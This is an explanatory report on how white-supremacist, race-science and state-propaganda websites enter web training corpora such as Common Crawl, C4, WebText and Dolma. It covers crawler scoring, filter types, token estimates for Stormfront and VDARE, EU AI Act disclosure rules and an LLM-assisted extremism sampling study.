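# White-supremacist and race-science websites in web training corpora

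## Web corpora, their filters and the sites in question

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict words from a body of text called the pretraining corpus. The larger corpora contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the text comes from the public web, which includes forums where white supremacists gather, as well as journals and blogs that argue for inborn racial differences in intelligence. Researchers and journalists have searched the open corpora for such sites. The best-known search is the Washington Post's 2023 ranking of the websites in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google made by filtering a web crawl from April 2019.

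### From web page to text file

Most public corpora are built from the archive of Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, to give outsiders the sort of web data that only search companies had. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI made the first ChatGPT. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and more recently OpenAI also run their own crawlers. Outsiders can see very little of what these collect.

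Take one page: a column on VDARE, an American site that campaigned against immigration, as it stood in April 2019. Nothing the column argues affects whether Common Crawl fetches it. The crawler works from a database of web addresses (about 25 billion in August 2023), and a score largely decides which of them it visits. Common Crawl computes that score for each domain, the name that identifies a website, such as example.org. The measure is harmonic centrality. For a domain x, it adds up, over every other domain y, one divided by the number of links d(y, x) that it takes to get from y to x:

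$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

A domain that links directly to VDARE's domain adds 1 to VDARE's score, and a domain two links away adds a half. A higher score gets a site into the crawl and raises the number of its pages that the crawler takes, though the crawler never takes the whole site. A link counts the same whether the linking page's author admires or denounces VDARE, so a notorious site can score quite high.

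Common Crawl stores the page's code and publishes a second version with only the text. The automatic extraction is rough. EleutherAI, the non-profit lab behind the Pile corpus, found menu items mixed in with the prose and re-extracted the text from the code. Either way, the column is now a few kilobytes of plain text and a web address, and most later filters have to work from these alone, without the layout, pictures or neighbouring pages. They also have to be fast, because the November 2026 crawl alone holds 2.2 billion pages, by Common Crawl's count.

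### Common Crawl's policy on hate speech

Common Crawl deliberately does not remove hate sites from its archive. Its director told Baack that researchers who want to measure how common hate speech is in a country need that material, and that "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification". The director also said that removing pages from the archive was the wrong way to change what a language model does, and that this work belonged "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

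Common Crawl once reasoned the same way about spam, which it described in 2017 as "a valid object of research". Spam has since lost that protection, partly because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler. By 2023 it was the only kind of content on which staff intervened manually. Site owners can block the crawler with a short file of instructions, as the New York Times and Facebook have done, or send a legal request, and Common Crawl now publishes the full list of those requests. Neither method excludes a white-supremacist site whose owner wants readers. Since 2025 users have also had labels for quality and for topics such as medicine and education, which help them sort the archive but don't remove anything from it. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, states the organisation's aim as a dataset "representative of the open web".

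This policy is reasonable for an archive whose users were mostly academics until about 2020, but problems arise when model builders use the data. Most of those in Baack's review did no filtering of their own and used a version that someone else had already filtered, often C4 or EleutherAI's. Those filters were mainly meant to remove pornography and leftover menu text.

### The filters

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every filter into a function v(x), which gives a page x a number, and a rule that uses the number to make a decision. The simplest rule is to keep the page if v(x) is above a threshold t. Corpus builders tend to start with filters that need little compute and remove a lot of text, and run specialised ones later, but the order varies and few corpora use every kind.

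A language filter estimates the probability that a page is in the wanted language and drops pages that score below a threshold. C4 used a threshold of 0.99 for English. Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, used 0.5, which still removed 61.7% of web pages. A strict threshold can also remove English pages written in minority dialects such as African-American Vernacular English, because the detectors are biased against them.

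A domain blocklist is a list of websites to exclude from a corpus. If vdare.com is on the list, all its pages are left out, regardless of their content. RefinedWeb, a corpus from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, used a list of 4.6 million addresses that a French university maintains mainly for school internet filters. Its builders also scored addresses for suspicious words. They meant both filters to remove only adult content.

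A keyword filter drops any page that contains a word from a banned list. C4's filter removes a page for a single occurrence, regardless of who wrote the word or why.

A quality filter keeps pages that resemble a reference set of good writing. Builders usually train a small classifier to distinguish the reference texts, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, then score every page with it. Others train a simple language model on Wikipedia and favour pages whose wording it predicts well. GPT-3's builders made the selection partly random. They kept a page whenever a random draw exceeded one minus its score, so a few low-scoring pages got in. Which pages pass depends heavily on the reference set. EleutherAI's consisted of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, and Baack thinks it likely that some of those links came from the toxic communities that Reddit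 struggled for years to moderate. Neither RefinedWeb nor Dolma uses this kind of quality filter.

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how rude, hateful or abusive a text is likely to seem, and corpus builders drop texts that score too high. Some builders train a simple classifier themselves, while others send the text to an outside service such as Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit.

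A duplicate filter removes repeated text. Exact copies are easy, since a program can reduce each page to a short fingerprint and compare fingerprints. For near-copies it cuts each page into overlapping runs of words and compares the two sets of runs, A and B, by the share they have in common:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

DeepMind deduplicated its MassiveText corpus by comparing runs of thirteen words and removing one page of any pair whose similarity score was above 0.8. This can reduce an article reprinted on fifty sites to a single copy, but it doesn't remove that last copy. The reduction still helps, because models memorise a text more readily the more often it recurs.

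### The sites

The crudest material comes from imageboards, where anonymous users post pictures and short messages. The usual example is 4chan's politics board, where users routinely use slurs. A hack took 4chan offline in April 2025, but it later returned. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi commentary site with a message board, was similarly abusive but had an editor, Andrew Anglin. It ran from 2013 until April 2026.

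Don Black, a former grand wizard of the Ku Klux Klan, ran Stormfront as a dial-up bulletin board before moving it to the web in the mid-1990s. *Fractures on the (Storm-)Front* (David, 2025) calls it the longest-standing far-right extremist forum. By 2015 it had nearly 300,000 registered users. They discussed Nazism and Holocaust denial, but the forum also had sections on theology, homemaking, homeschooling and "Science, Technology and Race". Its rules discouraged racial slurs and prohibited threats of violence, though some observers thought the restraint did not extend past the opening page. The site stopped responding in 2026.

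VDARE looked like a political magazine. Peter Brimelow, a former editor at Forbes and columnist at National Review, published immigration commentary on it, and its contributors included Ann Coulter, Pat Buchanan and Michelle Malkin. *White Nationalist Website VDARE Suspends Operations Amid Legal Scrutiny* (Gais, 2024) describes it as a bridge between mainstream Republican opponents of immigration and the white nationalist fringe. The site no longer publishes, and a notice on it, quoted in RealClearInvestigations' *Why Is New York's AG Targeting a Castle in West Virginia* (2025), says the New York attorney general had "battered" it "into suspension on July 23, 2024". The attorney general is suing Brimelow and his wife over the foundation's money and says they never dissolved the organisation and still solicit donations, according to Courthouse News. Some of the writing has moved to Substack,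 where *The War On Easter, 2026* (Fulford, 2026) is the kind of medley Fulford used to write for VDARE.

American Renaissance, which Jared Taylor started in 1990 as a printed newsletter, is the most similar site that was still publishing in 2025. It runs essays and news digests on race, crime and intelligence in a deliberately restrained tone.

Other outlets look like science. *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal founded in 1960, and OpenPsych, a group of online journals started in 2014, publish papers with abstracts, regressions and reference lists. Many of these papers are about group differences in IQ. Both outlets were still publishing papers in 2025. Blogs such as Human Varieties cover the same material less formally.

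A website's pages can still enter a training corpus after the site closes, because builders commonly combine the latest crawl with older ones. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and VDARE's columns from 2019 remain in whichever crawls fetched them.

### What to call them

White supremacism is the political belief that white people are superior or ought to rule. White nationalism, the label most often applied to VDARE, is the demand for a nation defined by race, though some white nationalist leaders say they want separation and not rule over anyone. Hereditarianism is the claim that genes explain much of the average difference between racial groups in measured intelligence or behaviour. "Race science" is a critics' term for writing that presents a ranking of races as a scientific finding.

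White supremacism and race science can occur separately. A Stormfront member may argue entirely from scripture or the fall of Rome and never mention genes, and a psychologist may hold the hereditarian view without having a political programme. American Renaissance combines the two, which is one reason people use the terms interchangeably.

The main professional bodies in genetics reject the ranking of races. The American Society of Human Genetics stated in 2018 that humans do not divide into biologically distinct subcategories, that most genetic variation runs in gradients, and that genetics therefore does not support claims that one group is superior. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies advised researchers to stop using race as a stand-in for genetic variation. Hereditarians generally answer that races can differ on average without having sharp boundaries.

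Some of them also reject the labels. Taylor calls his position "race realism" and denies being a white supremacist, partly because he rates East Asians above whites in intelligence. Charles Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which held that genes probably play some part in the gap between Black and white test scores. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group that tracks extremists, lists him as a white nationalist, and he has published an annotated copy of its entry disputing it.

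Brimelow sued the New York Times for $5 million in 2020 over articles that described him and VDARE's content as "white nationalist", "white supremacist" and "antisemitic". Courthouse News's *Second Circuit affirms New York AG subpoenas preclude VDARE's First Amendment claims* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case, holding that some of the descriptions were opinion and that the newspaper could base another on its own reading of his work. An appeals court agreed, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The courts allowed the newspaper to use these words but did not rule that they were accurate. The Southern Poverty Law Center and the Anti-Defamation League both class VDARE as a white nationalist hate group, while Scannell's CNN article *Far-right activists 'looted' corporate assets to buy a castle* uses the more careful phrase "platform for white nationalist and anti-immigration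 viewpoints".

In April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center on eleven counts of fraud and conspiracy over some $3 million in alleged payments to informants inside extremist groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Charges Southern Poverty Law Center With Bank Fraud* (2026). Hardee (2026), in *The Politically Motivated Indictment of Southern Poverty Law Center*, argues that the case is political and legally weak. The charges concern how the group moved its money, not whether any particular listing is justified.

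### Two ways for a filter to fail

A filter can miss pages its builders wanted to exclude and remove pages they would have wanted to keep. With most filters, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, if a toxicity classifier drops pages at a lower score, it lets through fewer hateful pages but removes more harmless ones.

When targets are rarer, a filter with the same error rates removes more non-target pages for each target it catches. In an invented example, a crawl has a million pages, 1,000 of which are targets, and a filter removes 90% of the targets and 1% of everything else. It removes 900 targets and misses 100, but it also removes 9,990 other pages, about eleven for every target it catches.

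Different filters wrongly remove different kinds of harmless pages. Albalak and colleagues report that keyword lists remove some legal and medical writing. The list behind C4 has also removed harmless pages by and about gay and transgender people. Quality filters can be biased too. In one test that the survey describes, a copy of GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to high-school newspaper articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Checking a filter for errors requires reading what it kept and dropped, or training a model on the result. Both are slow and expensive, and builders often publish filters with little evidence about their effects.

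We can count a filter's errors only if we know what its builders meant it to remove. RefinedWeb's blocklist was meant to catch pornography, so it hasn't failed if it lets a race-science paper through. A Stormfront thread about homeschooling might contain nothing that a reader would object to. A blocklist that names the forum removes the thread, while a toxicity classifier probably leaves it in. Which result is wrong depends on whether the builders set out to exclude a website or a kind of writing.

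## Counts of websites in C4 and other corpora

The simplest way to look for white-supremacist sites in a training corpus is to group its pages by website and add up the text from each. This works well for C4, which records the web address of every page. In April 2023 the Washington Post counted C4's sites this way with the Allen Institute for AI, which later built the Dolma corpus. Much of what people repeat about hate sites in training data comes from that count.

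### The April 2023 ranking

Google published C4 as a set of scripts that anyone could run on the April 2019 crawl to get the same corpus. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) points out that this would cost thousands of dollars. The Allen Institute for AI ran the scripts and put its copy online. It contains about 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents, each of which is the text from a single web address.

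Dodge and colleagues had already ranked the websites in this copy by tokens, but published only the top 25. Google's patent search came first. The rest included Wikipedia, large newspapers, open-access science publishers and the document-sharing site Scribd. Few of these were among the 25 most visited sites on the web, because a site's rank in C4 depends on how much prose it has, regardless of its traffic.

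The Post ranked far more of the corpus and built a tool for looking up individual sites. Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* gives the main results. Google Patents supplied 0.46% of all tokens, Wikipedia 0.19%, Scribd 0.07% and the New York Times 0.06%. Breitbart, the right-wing American news site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, were among the 200 largest sites. Stormfront ranked 27,505th. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organise harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004% of the tokens. The Post also placed VDARE among the 1,000 largest sites.

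The four largest sites in C4 are a patent database, an encyclopedia, a document library and a newspaper, and together they supplied only 0.78% of the text. These figures appear in Gizmodo's article and contradict its summary that C4 "mostly relied on some heinous sources". C4 draws on so many sites that even one in the top 200 supplied a very small share, so we need amounts of text, rather than site rankings, to judge how much white-supremacist text the corpus contains.

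### From ranks to tokens

Kiwi Farms makes up 0.00004% of C4's 156 billion tokens, which is about 62,000 tokens, or roughly the length of a short novel. Since the Post's percentage has only one significant digit, the true figure could be anywhere from 55,000 to 70,000. The average C4 document has about 430 tokens, so 62,000 tokens is equivalent to about 150 ordinary web pages.

A rank is harder to convert into a token count, because we need to know the size of another site in the same list. In *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, Willison (2023) looked up a personal blog in the Post's tool and found it in 106,649th place, with 189,767 tokens. Stormfront ranked almost 80,000 places higher, so it supplied more tokens than the blog. CryptoSlate's *Top AI dataset pulls data from BitcoinTalk, Steemit, and U.S. SEC* puts the website of the US Securities and Exchange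 Commission 39th, with 36 million tokens, which gives an upper limit for Stormfront.

Those limits are a factor of 190 apart. We can narrow the range by assuming that the size of a site falls as a power of its rank, which is often roughly true of websites. Fitting a curve through the two known sites gives, for a site of rank r,

$$T(r) \approx 36{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\frac{r}{39}\right)^{-0.66}$$

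This comes to about 470,000 tokens for Stormfront and about 4.2 million for a site ranked 1,000th, so VDARE probably supplied at least 4.2 million.

The curve gives only rough estimates. It puts the New York Times, which ranks fourth, at 163 million tokens, but the newspaper's reported share works out to 94 million. It underestimates Google Patents by a similar factor. The estimates for Stormfront and VDARE could easily be off by as much, though Stormfront's figure cannot be below Willison's 189,767.

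| Site | Rank in C4 | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patents | 1 | 720 million | reported share |
| Wikipedia | 2 | 300 million | reported share |
| New York Times | 4 | 94 million | reported share |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | 39 | 36 million | reported count |
| VDARE | in the top 1,000 | at least about 4 million | curve |
| Stormfront | 27,505 | about 470,000 | curve |
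| Willison's blog | 106,649 | 189,767 | reported count |
| Kiwi Farms | not reported by Gizmodo | 62,000 | reported share |

On these figures, about three in every million tokens in C4 came from Stormfront. That equals some 1,100 average pages, which is very little for so large a forum. VDARE supplied perhaps nine times as much, or about 10,000 average pages. Both are tiny fractions of C4 but still a lot of text, and VDARE's share would fill some forty books.

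Gizmodo reports that 4chan ranked 484,297th, which would mean it has less text than Willison's blog. That would be odd for such a busy site, and the ranking depends on how the Post grouped addresses.

 

Many sites spread their pages over subdomains. Google Patents ranks first as patents.google.com, separately from the rest of Google. In April 2019, 4chan kept its threads at boards.4chan.org and had moved its tamer boards to another domain, 4channel.org. If the Post counted each address separately, the 4chan.org entry would cover little more than the front page and the rules. Threads copied to archive sites would count towards those sites. A low rank is still plausible, because 4chan deletes its threads within days and C4's banned-word rule would remove many of the rest, but the reported number is too uncertain to compare with Stormfront's.

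### Why VDARE might outrank Stormfront

VDARE's lead doesn't prove that C4's filters pass polite racism and stop the crude kind, because a site's total in C4 depends on both how much of it Common Crawl fetched and how much of that survived Google's filters. A nine-to-one lead could come from a ninefold difference in either the amount fetched or the share that survived, with the other equal for both sites.

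Dodge and colleagues host a version of the crawl with only the language filter applied, which has 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens. C4's other filters removed two-thirds of those documents and almost nine-tenths of the text. They dropped every line that did not end in a full stop or similar mark, every line with fewer than three words and every document with fewer than five sentences. Edited columns in whole paragraphs easily pass these rules, but forum members often write fragments and leave off the final full stop. A page of a forum thread also contains posts by several people, so a banned word in one post removes the whole page.

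The filters therefore plausibly favoured VDARE. But the crawler may also have collected more pages from VDARE, since the number it takes from a site depends partly on links from other sites, and political magazines and their critics often link to VDARE. Counting both sites in the lightly filtered version and in C4 would separate the two explanations. The reports of the 2023 audit give only the C4 figures, so VDARE's lead is at most suggestive evidence that the filters favoured it.

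A token count also doesn't show which pages were included. Stormfront's 470,000 tokens could be mostly Holocaust denial or mostly homemaking advice. Even ordinary news sites of similar rank can differ in how they write about a group. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Across C4, the share of positive words was 7.5 percentage points higher for "Jewish" than for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles, though both outlets are among the 25 largest sites in the corpus.

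A site's share of C4 can also differ from its share of a chatbot's training data. Google trained its T5 model on C4, and Gizmodo reports that C4 made up 12.5% of the data for LaMDA, the model behind Google's Bard, and 15% of the data for Meta's first LLaMA. At that proportion, C4 would have contributed about one Stormfront token to every two million tokens of LLaMA's data. Another 67% of LLaMA's data came from Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020, which Meta had filtered differently. The Post's ranking doesn't cover those snapshots, so Stormfront could be more or less common in them than in C4. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data for GPT-4, which it had released a month before the audit.

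### Links from Reddit in GPT-2's training data

An older audit came closer to examining a particular model's training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on WebText, a corpus of about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to. Reddit served as a simple quality filter, on the assumption that a page is probably worth reading if people vote for the post that links to it. Two other researchers built an open imitation, OpenWebText, from pages linked in posts with a score of at least 3.

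In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) traced where these pages had come from. They had the text of both OpenWebText and GPT-2's training data, but web addresses only for OpenWebText. They looked up each address in a public archive of Reddit posts to find which subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, had shared it. They also compared the addresses of news sites with an existing set of ratings for factual reliability. At least 2.3 million texts appeared in both corpora, and for those pages, what they learned from the OpenWebText addresses also applied to GPT-2's training data.

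Subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined had linked to at least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3% of the corpus (a quarantined forum stays open but is harder to reach). At least 63,000 of these documents were also in GPT-2's training data. About 40,000 documents in GPT-2's training data had appeared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. At least 272,000 of the documents in both datasets came from news sites with low or mixed reliability ratings.

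These figures are all minimums, because the matched documents cover only 29% of the material and both the Reddit archive and the reliability ratings are incomplete. When OpenAI built WebText, it excluded a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. Pages shared on r/WhiteRights evidently still got in, though some may have entered through links on other subreddits.

The 4,000 documents from r/WhiteRights make up about one in every 2,000 documents in GPT-2's corpus, but this figure is not directly comparable to Stormfront's three tokens per million in C4. Gehman and colleagues counted pages that members of r/WhiteRights had shared, and people on a white-nationalist forum share plenty of ordinary news, often to complain about it. A local newspaper's crime report would count as a document from r/WhiteRights if a member had shared it. One example that the team printed attacks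 the "anti White media" and calls for publicly shaming journalists, but it is unknown how many of the other pages resemble it.

The news ratings have the same weakness, since an unreliable outlet can publish an accurate story. However, less reliable news sites tended to have a larger share of documents that a toxicity classifier marked as toxic, with a rank correlation of −0.35. This moderate correlation would be a poor basis for judging any single page.

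The audit also supports Baack's suspicion about the reference set for EleutherAI's quality filter, since Gehman and colleagues found links from toxic communities in a corpus built with the same three-vote rule. The rule selects links that a community likes, and r/WhiteRights users upvoted white-nationalist writing.

### State propaganda in Common Crawl

Researchers now apply the same kind of count to state propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl for several Russian and Chinese influence operations. The lab collected addresses from the propaganda sites' directories and checked them against Common Crawl's published index of fetched addresses, so it did not need to download any corpus.

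The largest increase was in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish propaganda in bulk. Common Crawl's whole archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl probably also began to rate the domain more highly.

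The lab then tested whether a model had learned the text, which the Post had not done. It gave the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The model produced the rest of the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

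DFRLab succeeded with RT but not with another Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from Doppelgänger's site Reliable Russian News during 2023, but the lab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab takes this as evidence that a page can be in Common Crawl without reaching a model's training data. That is true in general, since Meta filters and deduplicates the data it takes, but the test is weak evidence for it because models mostly reproduce texts that appear many times in their training data. Llama could have trained on each Doppelgänger page once and learned something from it, yet still failed to reproduce it. The RT result shows that the article was in the model's training data, but it could have come from copies on other websites.

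The Chinese network Glassbridge had many sites in the index but almost no text. Its pages load their articles with a script after the browser opens them, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved the pages without the articles. Counting only addresses would have greatly overestimated the network's presence. Press releases on the same sites loaded without scripts, and Llama reproduced one of them, an advertisement for a Chinese state documentary about the Iraq War, nearly word for word.

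The count alone doesn't justify DFRLab's expectation that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on matters of interest to Russia. The forty thousand pages are about 0.002% of the roughly two billion in a single crawl. The lab could not test their effect because most of them are newer than Llama 3.1's training data. They might matter more on obscure subjects about which little else has been written, as the lab argues in the case of the biological laboratories.

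The same procedure would work for VDARE or American Renaissance. A researcher could list each site's articles, count how many each crawl fetched, check that the saved pages contain text, and compare the total with what remains in C4. This would resolve much of the uncertainty about VDARE's lead over Stormfront.

### Website lists under the EU's AI Act

All these audits rely on open data or on guesses about how companies used it. The European Union's AI Act should in principle reduce the guessing, because it requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form of the summary.

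A company that crawls the web itself must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission asks for main domain names such as example.com, without prefixes, which would avoid the confusion over boards.4chan.org.

If Google had to list the top 10% of sites in C4, the list would include Stormfront, which ranks 27,505th. The reported rank for 4chan shows that C4 has at least 484,297 sites, so the top 10% would contain at least 48,000. A small company's list of the top 1,000 would include VDARE but not Stormfront.

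But the rule does not apply to C4, or to most of the data in this report. The Commission exempts public datasets that someone else compiled, and names Common Crawl as an example. For a large dataset of this kind, the company only has to name the dataset and link to it. That is enough for C4, since anyone can download it and count the websites in it. If the dataset is a raw Common Crawl snapshot, the company can filter it however it likes and only has to describe in general terms how it chose the parts it used.

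Even a complete list would not let readers convert ranks to token counts. Companies don't have to say how much came from each domain, and they report the total amount of text only in very broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It is also unclear how they should measure a site's size. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, noted that the Commission had not made clear whether companies should rank text, images and video separately or together. In a combined ranking, video sites could push a text-only forum like Stormfront far down the list.

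The form also asks companies to describe how they remove illegal content, such as with blocklists and classifiers. Much white-supremacist writing is legal in many EU countries, and the Commission leaves out filtering done for other reasons, such as making a model more capable. A company could therefore block VDARE, or decide not to, without saying so on the form.

### The summaries published so far

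Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded the first five documents they could find in January 2026 on 242 criteria. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. In its document for the Phi-4 model, which may not have been meant as an official summary, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data in training with a sentence about obeying the law on personal information. The document scored zero for its section on crawled and scraped data.

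The big companies have since published summaries, but without the lists. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, reviewed the summaries available in August 2026 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No company had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so outsiders could not look up the right snapshot. By December the group had found 80 summaries and thought that 46 models still lacked one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades as its summary for GPT-5.2.

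Open models do better. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus received an A and an A+, and Blankvoort and colleagues marked the usefulness of its section on crawled data as "not applicable", as they did for Hugging Face's SmolLM3. These projects build on public datasets, which a researcher can download and sort by domain, though the result would only approximate the model's training data. In its summary for Apertus v1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) describes removing toxic text and the pages of site owners who had opted out of AI crawling, even if they opted out after the crawl. A researcher would have to repeat those steps before counting.

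So nobody can yet use a published summary to repeat the Post's count for a leading commercial model. The EU has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent model companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

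## Samples of pages read or classified for hate and extremism

Researchers can estimate how much hateful writing a corpus contains by drawing pages at random and judging each one by its text. A count by website covers only the sites that someone thinks to look up, misses racist comments under news articles, and doesn't distinguish between pages of the same forum. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma and estimated that about one in 2,000 contains extremist or hateful writing. An earlier study of Common Crawl had estimated that about one page in twenty contains hate speech. Most of that hundredfold gap probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted and from their tools' errors.

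### Three definitions of extremism

Nikolaev and Mattheis used language models to pick out candidates from 200,000 documents, which were too many to read closely. They gave each model one document at a time, along with a definition of extremist speech, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the document met it. They instructed the models to judge only the text, not its source or author.

The British government defines extremism as promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to make it easier for others to do either. J.M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, defines it as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group, which can range from verbal attacks to genocide. Alex Schmid, a terrorism scholar, describes it as politics, usually on the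 far left or far right, that the moderate mainstream does not accept. Schmid also lists typical traits, such as intolerance, hostility to democracy and a willingness to use violence.

These definitions mostly concern what a writer wants done to other people or to democracy. A paper that claims a genetic gap in intelligence between races, without calling for any action, would probably meet none of them. The study therefore leaves out much of race science and includes left-wing and religious extremism unrelated to white supremacism.

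The four models were Meta's Llama 3.3, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Google's Gemma 4. Each model checked the sample once per definition, and once more with a prompt that combined all three definitions to find documents that met any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then rechecked every flagged document using the combined definitions. The table gives the number of documents each model flagged, followed by the number GPT-4o mini confirmed.

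| Model | Berger | Schmid | British government | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

The effect of a definition depends on the model. Switching from the British definition to Berger's more than doubles Llama's count but cuts Qwen 2.5's by over a quarter. Berger's wording requires the model to infer who the writer's group is and what counts as hostility, and Nikolaev and Mattheis think it suits exploration better than routine screening. The other two definitions are worded very differently but pick out mostly the same documents. After the recheck, Gemma had 157 documents for Schmid's definition and 150 for the British one, with 135 in common.

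The combined prompt also tested consistency. A document that meets Berger's definition necessarily meets at least one of the three, so the last column should have the largest numbers. Llama instead flagged more documents with Berger's definition alone, and it rejected a third of them when the definition appeared alongside the other two. Nikolaev and Mattheis consider its results unreliable. They prefer Qwen 3.5, partly for its consistency. By their own counts, it lost about 10% of its documents in this test, so it was hardly more consistent than Gemma, which lost 11% on average. They report an average loss of only 3% for Qwen 3.5, but that figure belongs to the older Qwen 2.5.

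The models' combined counts ranged from 390 to 1,262 before the recheck and from 217 to 280 after it. The narrower range is weaker confirmation than it looks, because GPT-4o mini made every final decision, so the totals partly reflect how one model classifies extremism. Gemma must also have missed at least 63 documents that GPT-4o mini would have accepted, since GPT-4o mini confirmed 280 of Llama's documents and 217 of Gemma's.

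### Thirty documents read by an expert

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read thirty of the documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. To count as extremist, a text had to contain known extremist narratives, promote extremist figures or repeat extremist conspiracy theories. Ten of the thirty were extremist, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing. Another six were hate speech without extremist narratives, and one was meant to make extreme ideas seem normal.

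Of the other thirteen documents, four were news reports, such as one on the trial of a British teenager accused of planning a school massacre. Four were angry or violent in tone but not extremist, and one was harmless. Mattheis could not classify the last four without knowing more about local politics. In one of these, a Pakistani politician says that people who speak against Nawaz Sharif will have their tongues ripped out. So even when two models had agreed on a document, there was nearly an even chance that it was neither extremist nor hateful.

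Two of the right-wing texts call for violence. One is a very long white nationalist page that attacks Jews and Black people, reprints writing by Andrew Anglin of the Daily Stormer and urges whites to organise for a coming civil war. The other calls on the United States to destroy Mecca. Only about four of the nine right-wing texts are mainly about race, and the rest attack Islam, the Vatican or the American government. The left-wing text describes how a Filipino factory worker came to join a communist guerrilla army.

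One of the four texts about race is a blog post by Ilana Mercer, a columnist born in South Africa, advertising a book about the country after apartheid. In the post, Mercer prefers the legal institutions of the apartheid era to those that replaced them. She refers readers to VDARE for the book's preface, but a count of VDARE's own pages would not include her post.

The borderline text is a talk that Michelle Malkin, a VDARE contributor, gave to the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, in December 2004. Malkin defends the wartime removal of 112,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and argues for special scrutiny of Muslims in the army, the police and the prison service. The talk cites opinion polls and wartime policy and contains no slurs. Nikolaev and Mattheis point out that writers of such texts often design them to comply with online platforms' rules. But nearly 200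 newspapers carried Malkin's column at the time, so a filter that removed this talk would also remove an argument from mainstream American politics.

Some of the labels depend on a small part of the document. One of the six hate-speech texts is an article from Debka, an Israeli news site, about Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition talks. The article is ordinary political commentary, and the abuse is in the readers' comments underneath. Dolma stores the article and comments as one continuous text, with no markers separating them.

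The three definitions produced different mixes of texts. Five of the ten texts for the British definition were right-wing extremism and none was plain hate speech, whereas four of Berger's ten were plain hate speech. Three of the four unclassifiable texts came from Schmid's definition. But the three sets of ten contained five, six and five texts that were either extremist or hateful, so these readings give no reason to prefer one definition over another.

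### From 100 documents to 2.5 million

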